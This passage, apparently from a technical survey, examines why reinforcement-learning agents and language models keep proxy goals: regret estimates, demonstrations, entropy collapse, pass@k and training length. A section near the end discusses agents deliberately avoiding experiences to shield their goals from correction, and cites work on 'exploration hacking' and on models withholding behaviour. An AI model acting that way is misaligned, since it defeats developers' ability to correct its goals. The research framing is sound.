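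Regret can also be estimated using the critic. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes the positive value loss, which averages the amounts by which the agent did better than its critic predicted. It warns that this estimate is highly biased because it depends on what the current policy achieves, and that policy may be poor. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) argues that estimates based on the best past return also work poorly in the hardest levels, where a high return is unlikely. It proposes comparing the critic's estimate at the start with the best return it predicts from states along the agent's path. An agent that reached a promising state and turned away would then have a high estimated regret, even if it never finished the task.

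This could help when the critic has learned what the task rewards but the actor has not. It would probably not have worked in the CoinRun experiment, because the critic there also ignored the coin, so running past it would have seemed correct. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how, in general, bad estimates can lead to overlooking informative levels or to concentrating on levels where the agent does poorly only because of randomness.

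A second agent can also provide the comparison. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, in which an adversary looks for levels where one agent does much better than another. This reveals a proxy goal only if the two agents behave differently. If both run past the coin, neither earns a reward and the estimated regret is zero.

A more reliable method is to train a new policy on each level and see how well it does. In a maze where only the misplaced cheese gives a reward, a new policy gains nothing by learning to go to the corner. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that FARR does this, but that it can require a great deal of extra training, which leaves much less of a fixed training budget for the main agent. The new policy must also find the cheese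 for the method to work.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret to suit more capable systems, because these should also be better at finding or constructing rare levels with high regret. This is plausible if the extra capability also improves the regret estimates. An adversary that is good at constructing levels but relies on a critic with the same blind spot would not have this advantage.

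### Demonstrations and interventions

Another policy, such as a person's, can provide the success that the agent's own experience lacks. If a person reaches the misplaced cheese once, designers know that the level is solvable, have a return to compare with the agent's, and can start later episodes from points along the person's route. In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025) combined a few expert demonstrations with a simulator that could restart from any state. They found that choosing the starting states according to a measure of safety, based on episode length, made learning much faster. In a difficult exploration task with sparse rewards, their method needed less experience than the best earlier methods. The experiment supports using demonstrations to guide restarts, but it did not test whether the agents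 had learned a proxy.

Adding a demonstration directly to PPO's training batch helps little when the learner rarely takes the demonstrated action. If the learner gives that action a probability of 0.0001 and the demonstrator almost always takes it, PPO's reweighting reduces the sample's influence to about one ten-thousandth of normal. This is the same factor that makes rarely tried actions slow to correct.

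Training the network to imitate the demonstrated action avoids this, because the demonstration acts as a label and the update does not shrink when the agent is unlikely to take that action. However, the agent also learns the demonstrator's mistakes, and it can learn a false rule from the demonstrations, as other imitation learners do.

The demonstrations also have to include situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions. A thousand expert runs through standard CoinRun levels fit "go right" just as well as "get the coin". An intervention, in which a supervisor takes control while the agent is acting, starts from a situation the agent's own policy has reached. For example, a supervisor who sees the agent about to run past a coin can steer it to the coin. But interventions don't help with rooms the agent never enters, and the supervisor has to recognize the mistake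 in time.

Corrections may also need to continue. An agent that learned about the side room from a few demonstrations could lose what it learned after returning to the main path, just as the T-Maze agents stopped using the signal. Continuing to start some episodes in the room, or keeping the demonstrations in the agent's training data, could prevent this.

If no level available before deployment distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, neither restarts nor regret can reveal the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to asking an expert during deployment as an alternative, but the agent has to ask in time, and the CoinRun agent of Trinh and colleagues rarely did.

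## Language models trained on their own outputs

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It first learns to do this from an enormous amount of mostly human writing, a stage known as pretraining, so reinforcement learning starts from a policy that already has many habits. Developers then choose many of the training situations by supplying the prompts, but the model writes the responses. Its habits therefore determine which responses the training can reward or penalize.

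### Fixed prompts and sampled responses

The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and each action adds a token. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only if the model produces it. Otherwise its probability can fall only if other responses gain probability or the model generalizes from penalties on similar ones. Likewise, training cannot directly reward a good response that the model never writes.

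If a behaviour has probability $p$ in each response, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ responses is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.0001$ and 8,000 responses, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is about 55%, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000 responses. In one set of experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 128 prompts per training step and eight responses to each, or 1,024 responses, so 8,000 responses take about eight steps. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would have only a 23% chance of appearing in 250 such steps, yet a billion responses to users would contain about 1,000 cases of it.

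This assumes that every prompt is equally likely to bring out the behaviour. If it instead appears in 10% of responses to one kind of prompt, and that kind makes up 0.1% of the training set, the average rate is still 0.0001. But the chance of seeing the behaviour in 8,000 responses falls to 43%, because with eight responses to each prompt, the sample covers only 1,000 prompts and may include none of that kind. Developers who suspect the problem can add more such prompts, much as they could start a game-playing agent inside the side room.

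Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and compares responses to the same prompt with one another. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If seven of eight responses earn 1 and one earns 0, the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each success has 0.38. A rare failure therefore has a strong effect when it turns up. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so a problem that the model fails eight times out of eight teaches it nothing in that step.

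Developers have less control over a language model's training experience when the model works as an agent that searches the web or runs programs. The results of its earlier actions become part of the state, so a model that never opens a certain kind of document gets no training in what to do with one.

### How quickly the sampling narrows

Researchers usually track the variety of a model's outputs by its entropy, which for a single token is

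$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. The quantity $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens among which the model is effectively choosing. If one token is certain, $H$ is zero and $e^H$ is 1.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training in every run where they did nothing to prevent it. According to a 2025 blog post of the same title that summarizes their work, they trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Cui and colleagues fitted performance $R$ with the equation

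$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given setup. On this equation, a model improves by giving up variety, and its performance cannot rise above $b - a$, the value at zero entropy.

*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) reports the same decline in entropy for GRPO on models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The effective number of choices per token, $e^H$, therefore fell from about 1.21 to 1.07.

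Because the choices at each token multiply, even an average entropy of 0.070 nats per token corresponds to about $10^{15}$ equally likely responses over 500 tokens. Many of these would differ only in wording, and a model can keep rephrasing an answer while always taking the same approach. Token entropy is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a model still samples behaviour that would contradict a proxy goal.

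Cui and colleagues attribute the decline in entropy to which tokens training reinforces. When a token that is already likely turns out well, the update makes it more likely and entropy falls. When a rare token turns out well, the update raises entropy, but this happens less often because the model seldom samples rare tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause.

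Entropy declines more slowly when training limits the size of its updates to likely, well-rewarded tokens. The results page *Recipe* (2025), in the documentation of verl, a software library for this kind of training, reports that one such method kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did. Average scores over seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion.

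An entropy bonus of the kind used in PPO is harder to tune. *Magistral* (2025) reports tests of one on a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters. When the model trained only on mathematics problems, entropy fell despite the bonus. With the same bonus on a mixture of mathematics and programming problems, entropy grew out of control. Loosening the upper limit of the clipping rule, which lets the probability of a well-rewarded token rise further in one update, gave better results.

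Higher entropy is not always better. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that performance improved when one group deliberately minimized entropy, but treats the causal link between entropy and performance as an open question. A model that has learned the right answer should become more certain of it, but it may also become just as certain of an answer that is only adequate.

### Whether training adds abilities or only sharpens them

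Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They studied training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

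Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models they started from when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small. As $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. Over one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved in at least one of 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

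Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. Training raises the success rate to 90% on five of the problems and lowers it to zero on the others. Pass@1 is now 45%, and pass@256 is only 50%. The trained model is far more useful, but more sampling will never produce a correct answer to the other five problems.

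The base models' successes were mostly not lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark and found that the base model had given at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. They also raised the trained model's sampling randomness until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but it still did worse, so the lost variety was only part of the cause. Sampling 32 responses per prompt during training instead of eight didn't close the gap either.

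The researchers also claim, on weaker evidence, that every line of reasoning in the trained model was already present in the base model. They checked the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's responses, but only for two problems with 16 responses each. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports their general view in a different way, concluding that this kind of training improves results by changing the distribution of final outputs and does not change the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

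The opposing argument, cited in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), is that training runs often end after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to acquire new ways of reasoning. The best-known argument for longer training is the 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who report that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

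Yue and colleagues have a partial answer, because pass@256 fell as training went on in their own run, and further training might only lower it more. But they left open whether a model trained at a larger scale could eventually overtake the base model. Experiments in *STARE* (2026) suggest that the two sides may be describing different kinds of long run, since longer training is of little use if the model stops trying alternatives early. In a 5,000-step run on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, entropy under the standard method came close to zero within the first 1,000 steps. With a method that held entropy near 0.3, accuracy kept improving and was highest at the last step.

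### Building a response the model never sampled

The strongest evidence that training can go beyond the base model comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew everything the model had seen. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented a puzzle with 20 symbols and rules for replacing short strings with single symbols. They trained a small model from scratch on examples that applied one rule at a time. The model then had to reduce a long string to a target symbol within 256 tokens, and received a reward of 1 if its answer was well formed and ended with that symbol.

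Applying one rule at a time, it was impossible to finish the harder puzzles in the space allowed. Solving them required shortcuts that combined several rules in one step, and the pretraining examples contained none. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 puzzles with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles at these levels within 16 attempts. If the base model's success rate on a puzzle were as high as 0.3%, it would fail all 1,024 attempts only about 5% of the time, and even at that rate it would have less than a 5% chance of solving the puzzle in 16 attempts. The training evidently did more than slightly favour complete solutions that the base model could already sample.

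The valid shortcuts began to increase around the 5,000th training step and overtook single-rule moves around the 12,500th, which fits the argument that short runs miss behavior that emerges later. Step counts from such a small model don't transfer directly to large ones, though. Models that had seen rule applications in sustained chains during pretraining discovered the shortcuts, while models that had seen about as many applications scattered among other moves did not.

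Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one component at a time. After this stage, it rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After training with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. It also correctly used one shortcut that training had never required, on 7 of 9 test circuits.

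A response can be extremely rare because it requires several steps that are each only moderately rare. If a solution takes five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the complete solution. But if it first practises each step separately on easier problems until it succeeds 90% of the time, it produces the complete solution in 59% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this argument to claim that training on solvable parts produces lines of reasoning the base model lacked. In the earlier corridor with 20 forks, by contrast, the agent could not practise the correct turns anywhere else.

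The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* takes a middle position. Standard training on a model's own outputs cannot reach a response with a probability of exactly zero, and limited sampling can shrink the set of responses used in training. How much this matters depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. Networks seldom give any response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is the number of samples. Theoretical work cited in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) finds that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired responses well.

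So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured is common in ordinary runs but not inevitable. Both sides measured problem-solving ability, so neither result shows directly whether a language model would drop a proxy goal. If a model can combine skills it has practised into new ones, it might learn the intended behaviour without having sampled a complete example of it, but it could equally learn a more effective way of pursuing the proxy.

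### Training on fixed and fresh responses

Much of the training that shapes a language model's manner and refusals relies on human preferences between pairs of responses. Developers can train the model directly on a fixed collection of these pairs, which is called offline training. Or they can train a preference model to predict people's choices, then use it to evaluate new responses from the current language model, which is called online or on-policy training.

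Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two using the same loss function, so that only the source of the responses differed. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss was

$$\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)} - \frac{\beta}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the model it started from, and $\beta$ a constant. It is smallest when training has multiplied the odds of the better response over the worse one by $e^{\beta/2}$. The researchers compared models that had moved the same distance from $\pi_0$, because a model that changes more has more chance both to improve and to go wrong. A separate preference model then judged how often each model's responses beat those of a fixed reference model.

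Online training reached a higher peak performance than offline training on all four datasets (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat), even though both used the same human comparisons. The gap was larger for summarization and helpfulness. The comparison if anything favoured offline training, because its results were pooled over many settings and the online version was hardly tuned.

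Further tests did not convincingly support two obvious explanations for the gap, more varied data and better responses. Using a larger model or a different type of loss did not remove it either. Offline models became better at telling which of two responses was preferable, yet wrote worse responses themselves. Offline training did improve when it used data close to what the starting model would produce.

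The pattern resembles that of Ostrovski and colleagues' passive Atari agents, which also learned from data that didn't reflect their current mistakes. But Tang and colleagues warn that using older and smaller models than the best of the time might affect their conclusions. Their online models also got worse when they moved too far from their starting point, because they were learning to satisfy an imperfect preference model.

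Fresh responses alone may not be enough either. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which also samples from the current model but trains it to imitate only the successful responses. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts, such as replacing a string in a way no rule allowed.

Suppose four of eight responses succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the successes, including the one that contains the shortcut. GRPO also penalizes the three failures, so the shortcut becomes less likely overall. The reward does not check whether individual steps are valid, so the evidence against the shortcut comes from the model's own failures. GRPO would not discourage an invalid shortcut that always produced the right final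 symbol.

A clear advantage of fixed data is that, like a demonstration, it can contain responses the model would never write. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every value of $k$.

### How often a model must misbehave before training stops it

Zhao and colleagues measured what happened to rare bad outputs when they trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, to complete the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A classifier rewarded non-toxic completions, and they counted a completion as bad if it contained any word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Because the completions were so short, the researchers could compute the total probability of a bad output exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

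Two standard methods, PPO and a version of REINFORCE, cut this probability quickly at the start of training and then hardly reduced it further. The policy gradient would produce this pattern because it weights actions by their probability. The table applies the one-logit calculation to a bad behaviour that earns 1 less than the alternative, with a step size of 1 and 1,000 responses per update.

| Fall in the probability of the behaviour | Updates needed | Responses sampled | Bad responses among them |
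|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | about 900 | 900,000 | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | about 9,000 | 9 million | about 2,300 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | about 90,000 | 90 million | about 2,300 |

Each further tenfold reduction takes about the same number of bad responses, but the model takes ten times as long to produce them. The number 2,300 depends on the step size and the batch, and a real model could need far fewer if it generalizes from one bad response to others like it. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many times a language model must sample an unwanted behaviour before training removes it. Zhao and colleagues come closest, but they report how the probability falls with training, not how many bad samples the fall requires.

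Their remedy, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce low-scoring responses that the first might plausibly give, then trains the first to make those responses less likely. In the small experiment, this made bad outputs much less likely, with almost the same average reward. They also tested models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke bad responses. RePULSe again gave a better balance between average performance and the frequency of very low-scoring responses, although it made only half as many updates to the main model.

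The second model has to be different from the main model. When the researchers used the main model to look for its own bad responses, it found fewer as it improved, which recreated the original problem. The second model may also struggle if the main model rarely misbehaves from the start, whether by habit or because it deliberately withholds the behaviour, because it then has little to learn from. It can also find only responses that the reward model scores badly, and only on prompts the developers thought to include.

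## Whether training longer removes the proxy

An agent that runs past misplaced coins after 200 million steps of training might stop doing so after two billion. The argument for expecting this assumes that the training environment contains situations that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and that the agent keeps reaching them. It also assumes that each visit pushes the agent's policy away from the proxy goal, that these pushes add up, and that they change what the agent pursues everywhere rather than only teaching it an exception for the places it visited. If any of these assumptions is false, the proxy goal can survive however long training lasts.

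*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) describes a learning process that keeps adjusting an agent's motivations to match the reward function more closely. Byrnes has in mind a future AI that plans with a learned model of the world, and he sees the process as a danger because an agent that fits a flawed reward too well learns to exploit the flaws. In his account, goal misgeneralization happens when training fails to update an agent's desires, and reward exploitation happens when training updates them for the worse. The same process should gradually remove a proxy goal if the reward is correct, but if the reward is slightly wrong, longer training could replace the proxy with something no better.

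### Whether the environment contains the contradiction

In the standard CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right, so training longer on them gives the agent no evidence against the proxy "go right".

Training can miss levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal by chance if they are rare, and training longer then helps only if it brings new situations. Suppose a generator misplaces the coin in one level in a million. A fixed set of 100,000 levels, the number Langosco and colleagues used, would have a 9.5% chance of including such a level, and longer training would only replay the same set. If the generator instead made new levels throughout training, a 200-million-step run with the settings of Abdel Sadek and colleagues would include about 1.6 million levels and have a 79% chance of at least one misplaced coin. A run ten times as long would include about 16 misplaced coins.

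The theory of Abdel Sadek and colleagues treats longer training as a smaller permitted shortfall from the best possible average return. In the earlier example, where 1% of levels are distinguishing, pursuing the proxy everywhere lowers the average return by 0.008. An agent trained to within 0.004 of the best return can pursue the proxy in at most half of the distinguishing levels, and one trained to within 0.0008 can do so in at most a tenth. If only 0.01% of levels are distinguishing, the agent must be trained to within 0.000008 to guarantee that same limit of a tenth. If no levels are distinguishing, an agent can pursue the proxy everywhere and still get a perfect training score.

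An agent that keeps learning after release also trains on whatever it encounters, including situations its designers never thought of. Byrnes expects advanced systems to learn this way. Such an agent may meet the missing experience that contradicts its proxy goal, but by then it will already be acting on that goal in real use.

### How often the agent comes back

Suppose the distinguishing situation is a room that the agent can enter at most once per episode, and let $p_t$ be the probability that it enters in episode $t$. The expected number of visits is the sum of $p_t$ over all training episodes. The table compares three ways $p_t$ might change during training.

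| Chance of a visit in episode $t$ | Expected visits in a million episodes | In a billion | In unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | 14.4 | 21.3 | no limit |
| $1/t^2$ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| constant, one in a million | 1 | 1,000 | no limit |

If episodes are independent and the expected number of visits is infinite, the agent is certain to keep returning. If the expected number is finite, the agent is certain to stop visiting eventually. If the chance of a visit in episode $t$ is $1/t^2$, for example, the last visit usually comes within the first few episodes.

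A learner is greedy in the limit with infinite exploration if it tries every action in every state infinitely often while its policy settles on the actions it rates highest. Convergence proofs for simple on-policy learners, which keep a separate estimate for every state and action, rely on this condition. The condition can hold if the visit rate falls as $1/t$, but not if it falls as $1/t^2$.

The condition doesn't specify the waiting time, and neither does the guarantee that plain softmax policy gradient never stops sampling an action. With a rate of $1/t$, just over half of the 14 visits fall in the first 1,000 episodes, when the agent is still unskilled and may learn little from them. If the chance is instead a constant one in a million, visits grow in proportion to training, so the agent has fewer at first but overtakes the first agent in total visits after about 17 million episodes.

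Two rare choices in a row can break the condition even if each one satisfies it. Suppose that in episode $t$ the agent enters the side room with probability $1/t$ and, once inside, goes for the coin with probability $1/t$. It then reaches the coin with probability $1/t^2$, so however long training lasts, it reaches the coin at most about 1.6 times on average, almost all of them in the first few episodes. This problem goes away if how often the agent explores inside the room depends on how many times it has been there. If it tries the coin with probability $1/n$ on its $n$th visit, 14 visits give about three attempts on average, and the attempts never stop for good.

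A neural network has no such counter for each room. It shares weights between situations, so it may enter a room it has hardly ever seen with a strong habit of running right, learned in millions of levels outside. Adding a fixed amount of randomness would keep the agent visiting such rooms, but for a room behind many forks the fixed rate of visits could still be far below one in a million.

### When an agent stays away on purpose

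In these calculations, the agent stays out of the side room as a side effect of its habits. An agent that can plan might also stay out because it foresees how a visit would change it. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". For example, he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Smoking might well be rewarding, and the reward would change what he wants. An agent that wanted to reach the right-hand wall, and understood that finding coins elsewhere would train it to want coins, might avoid the side room for the same reason.

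Byrnes specifies that this requires an agent that understands itself and its situation and can act with foresight, which presumably rules out the CoinRun agents. He also notes that designers may welcome or regret the behaviour, which can protect either a good goal from a flawed reward or a proxy goal from correction.

Agents with goals for the future are usually expected to protect those goals, because they will achieve less of them if they stop caring about them. Byrnes imagines a man in the middle of a successful, years-long disarmament project who turns down a drug that would leave him at peace with the world exactly as it is. Byrnes considers this behaviour a very strong default but not an inevitable one, because an agent may have other desires that lead it to accept a change. People fear brainwashing, for example, but many are glad that their wishes changed as they grew older. One reader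 of the essay objected that we can learn little from this about far more capable agents, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. An agent might also want to prevent a change but be unable to.

Alex Turner (2022) reaches a related conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not automatically make the agent care about reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the AI's routines for recognizing and carrying rubbish. If the AI later works out that pressing the button would make it want to press the button more, it has no particular reason to press it, because it has not been trained to pursue button presses.

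Turner also argues that the convergence theorems don't apply to real agents. Under these theorems, a method that repeatedly passes value estimates back from each state to its neighbours will eventually send an agent across the world to take a highly rewarding drug, if the drug is there. But this guarantee holds only if the learner covers every state and action. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so designers won't build agents that explore this way.

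In Turner's example, the reward is an imperfect stand-in for tidying up, so it is good that the agent never learns to pursue it. With a proxy goal, the reward is correct but the agent has learned to pursue something else. The same reasoning then gives a reason to doubt that longer training will remove the proxy, because the higher reward in the side room does not attract an agent that has never received it.

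Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed this in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that an agent that understands the world well will do better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He added that incomplete exploration could keep an agent pursuing the task only if the task and the reward matched perfectly in practice. Byrnes replied that an agent could come to like the task first and then avoid situations where the task and the reward differ.

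Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought this plausible if such situations are few and the difference in them is large, but less so if there are always small differences. An agent with a proxy goal can avoid one side room, but not every maze in which fetching a surplus key wastes 20 steps. Deliberate avoidance is therefore most likely to protect a proxy that loses almost no reward in ordinary situations and a lot in a few recognizable ones. These are also the situations with the lowest ordinary visit counts.

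Jacob Cannell raised a different doubt. An agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, so he would expect it to collect the reward unless something else stopped it. Turner answered that people noticed how vices draw them in long before they knew anything about the brain's reward circuitry. He thought an agent might care a little about reward and still avoid an experience that would change its other goals.

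The incentive also depends on how training works. If each reward immediately strengthens the desire behind the action that earned it, an agent protects its goal by avoiding rewards for anything else. But if training compares whole policies by total reward and keeps the best, the agent has to score well to protect its goal, so it enters the side room and takes the coin. In that case, longer training would produce the right behaviour without removing the proxy goal.

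These exchanges are arguments about agents that plan, and neither essay reports an experiment. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that researchers can train language models to change how they explore in ways that influence later training.

### Whether each visit moves the policy enough

Once an agent is competent, its routine experience does little to keep it from changing. As in Suau's Key2Door figures, routine successes have tiny advantages and a rare surprise can have an advantage close to 1, so a few surprises could outweigh many routine successes.

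Routine episodes still change the policy, because their returns vary. In a crude model, each routine episode moves the relevant weights by 0.01 in a random direction, and each surprising episode moves them by 0.9 away from the proxy. The random moves mostly cancel out, so their typical combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of routine episodes.

| Episodes | Typical random drift | Total push from one surprise per 10,000 episodes | Total push if surprises become rarer as $1/t$ |
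|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 90 | 13 |
| 100 million | 100 | 9,000 | 17 |

Longer training favours correction if the agent keeps encountering surprises at a steady rate. But if surprises become rarer, the drift eventually outweighs the evidence they provide, and the agent would have been easier to correct early on. In practice the drift should shrink as the policy settles, unless the program normalizes advantages within each batch. This common PPO setting inflated the advantages of routine successes in Suau's experiments.

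The model also assumes that the network can still learn from a surprise. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it may not be able to. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using the off-policy algorithm SAC. In one condition, they let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new data points, the agent still had not recovered.

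Nobody would deliberately train an agent that way, so the researchers also tried a milder version with nine updates for each simulator step. This agent also performed poorly, but a new network trained on its stored experience improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore already gathered the data it needed but could not learn from it. A greedy learner that abandons a good option has a different problem, because its data lacks the evidence it needs.

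Their remedy was to reset some or all of the network's weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised SAC's average score over the middle half of results from 501 to 656. Performance dropped after each reset but recovered quickly. When the researchers also discarded the stored experience, the results were much worse.

All these experiments used a replay buffer, so the network trained on its earliest experience more often than on its latest. PPO deletes each batch after a few passes, so it should be less prone to this fault. It would also benefit less from resets, because it would have no stored experience from which to relearn the task. Even with a buffer, a reset should remove a proxy goal only if the buffer holds experience that contradicts it. Otherwise the reset network could learn the same proxy again.

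Later work treats early overfitting as one form of a broader problem, loss of plasticity, in which networks gradually become worse at learning anything new. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause is unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Dohare and colleagues' finding that standard deep networks lose all plasticity within a few million updates when their tasks keep changing. In the maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 200 million steps amount to about 120,000 updates and 1.5 billion steps to about 900,000. Runs several times longer than 1.5 billion steps would reach the range where Dohare and colleagues found the problem, though a single maze task changes much less than their tests did.

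Some evidence also comes from on-policy training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, taught a network to recognize handwritten digits from a collection in which some digits were common and others rare. They then trained it further with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The more lopsided the first collection, the longer the network took to improve on the rare digits and the fewer of its weights changed. Training mainly on the rare digits initially widened the range of images it could classify, but its errors on the common digits grew steadily and eventually reversed the gain. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that prolonged training of language models helps or harms for similar reasons, depending on how much existing ability the model can lose.

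Fading exploration can itself make learning harder. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied PPO agents with continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. These agents draw each action from a bell curve whose standard deviation $\sigma$ determines how much they explore, and $\sigma$ often collapses too early in training. They proved that, under mild conditions, the typical size of an update grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ as $\sigma$ approaches zero. The curvature of the training objective grows in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, so the largest stable step size shrinks with $\sigma^2$.

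If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradients become about ten times larger while the largest stable step becomes about a hundred times smaller. The agent then tries fewer unusual actions and learns less reliably from the ones it does try. When a policy chooses between separate moves, as in CoinRun, its updates instead vanish as it becomes certain. Grieco and colleagues don't claim to have found the general cause of plasticity loss, and they note that many proposed causes have counterexamples.

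An agent may also be unable to detect what makes the situation different. Trinh and colleagues found that a trained CoinRun agent probably doesn't internally represent the coin at all.

To see why this matters, suppose that on one screen in 100 a jump reaches a coin and gains 1, and on the other 99 the same jump wastes time and loses 0.02. A policy that can tell the screens apart should learn to jump only for the coin. A policy whose last layer receives the same signals from all 100 screens can learn only one response to them, and its average gain from jumping is

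$$\frac{1 - 99 \times 0.02}{100} = -0.0098.$$

The update therefore makes jumping less likely, even though the batch contains a good reason to jump. The agent can use that reason only after training changes the earlier layers so that they detect the coin.

PPO can build such a representation when the reward depends on it. Trinh and colleagues' expert supervisor was itself a PPO agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins, and Langosco and colleagues found that including even 2% of such levels in training made a large difference. But those agents encountered misplaced coins from the start of training, so we can't infer from these results how long an agent that had already learned to ignore coins would need. Trinh and colleagues proposed the missing representation as an explanation but did not test it by training the agent further. They conclude more generally that PPO fails to capture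 features of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward.

Byrnes describes how a person's fear of spiders may survive thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders. If just thinking of a spider sets off a strong physical alarm, the brain can treat that alarm as proof that the spider warrants it. Removing the fear can then take carefully planned exposure therapy. PPO's critic is partly protected from this kind of loop because real rewards enter its training targets.

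### An experiment with longer runs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested longer training on the dish task, where ordinary training had resisted goal misgeneralization best. They extended the runs from 200 million steps to 500 million for the regret-based methods and 1.5 billion for domain randomization, with three seeds for each setting. Every 100 million steps, they tested the agents on 256 mazes in which the cheese and the dish were apart.

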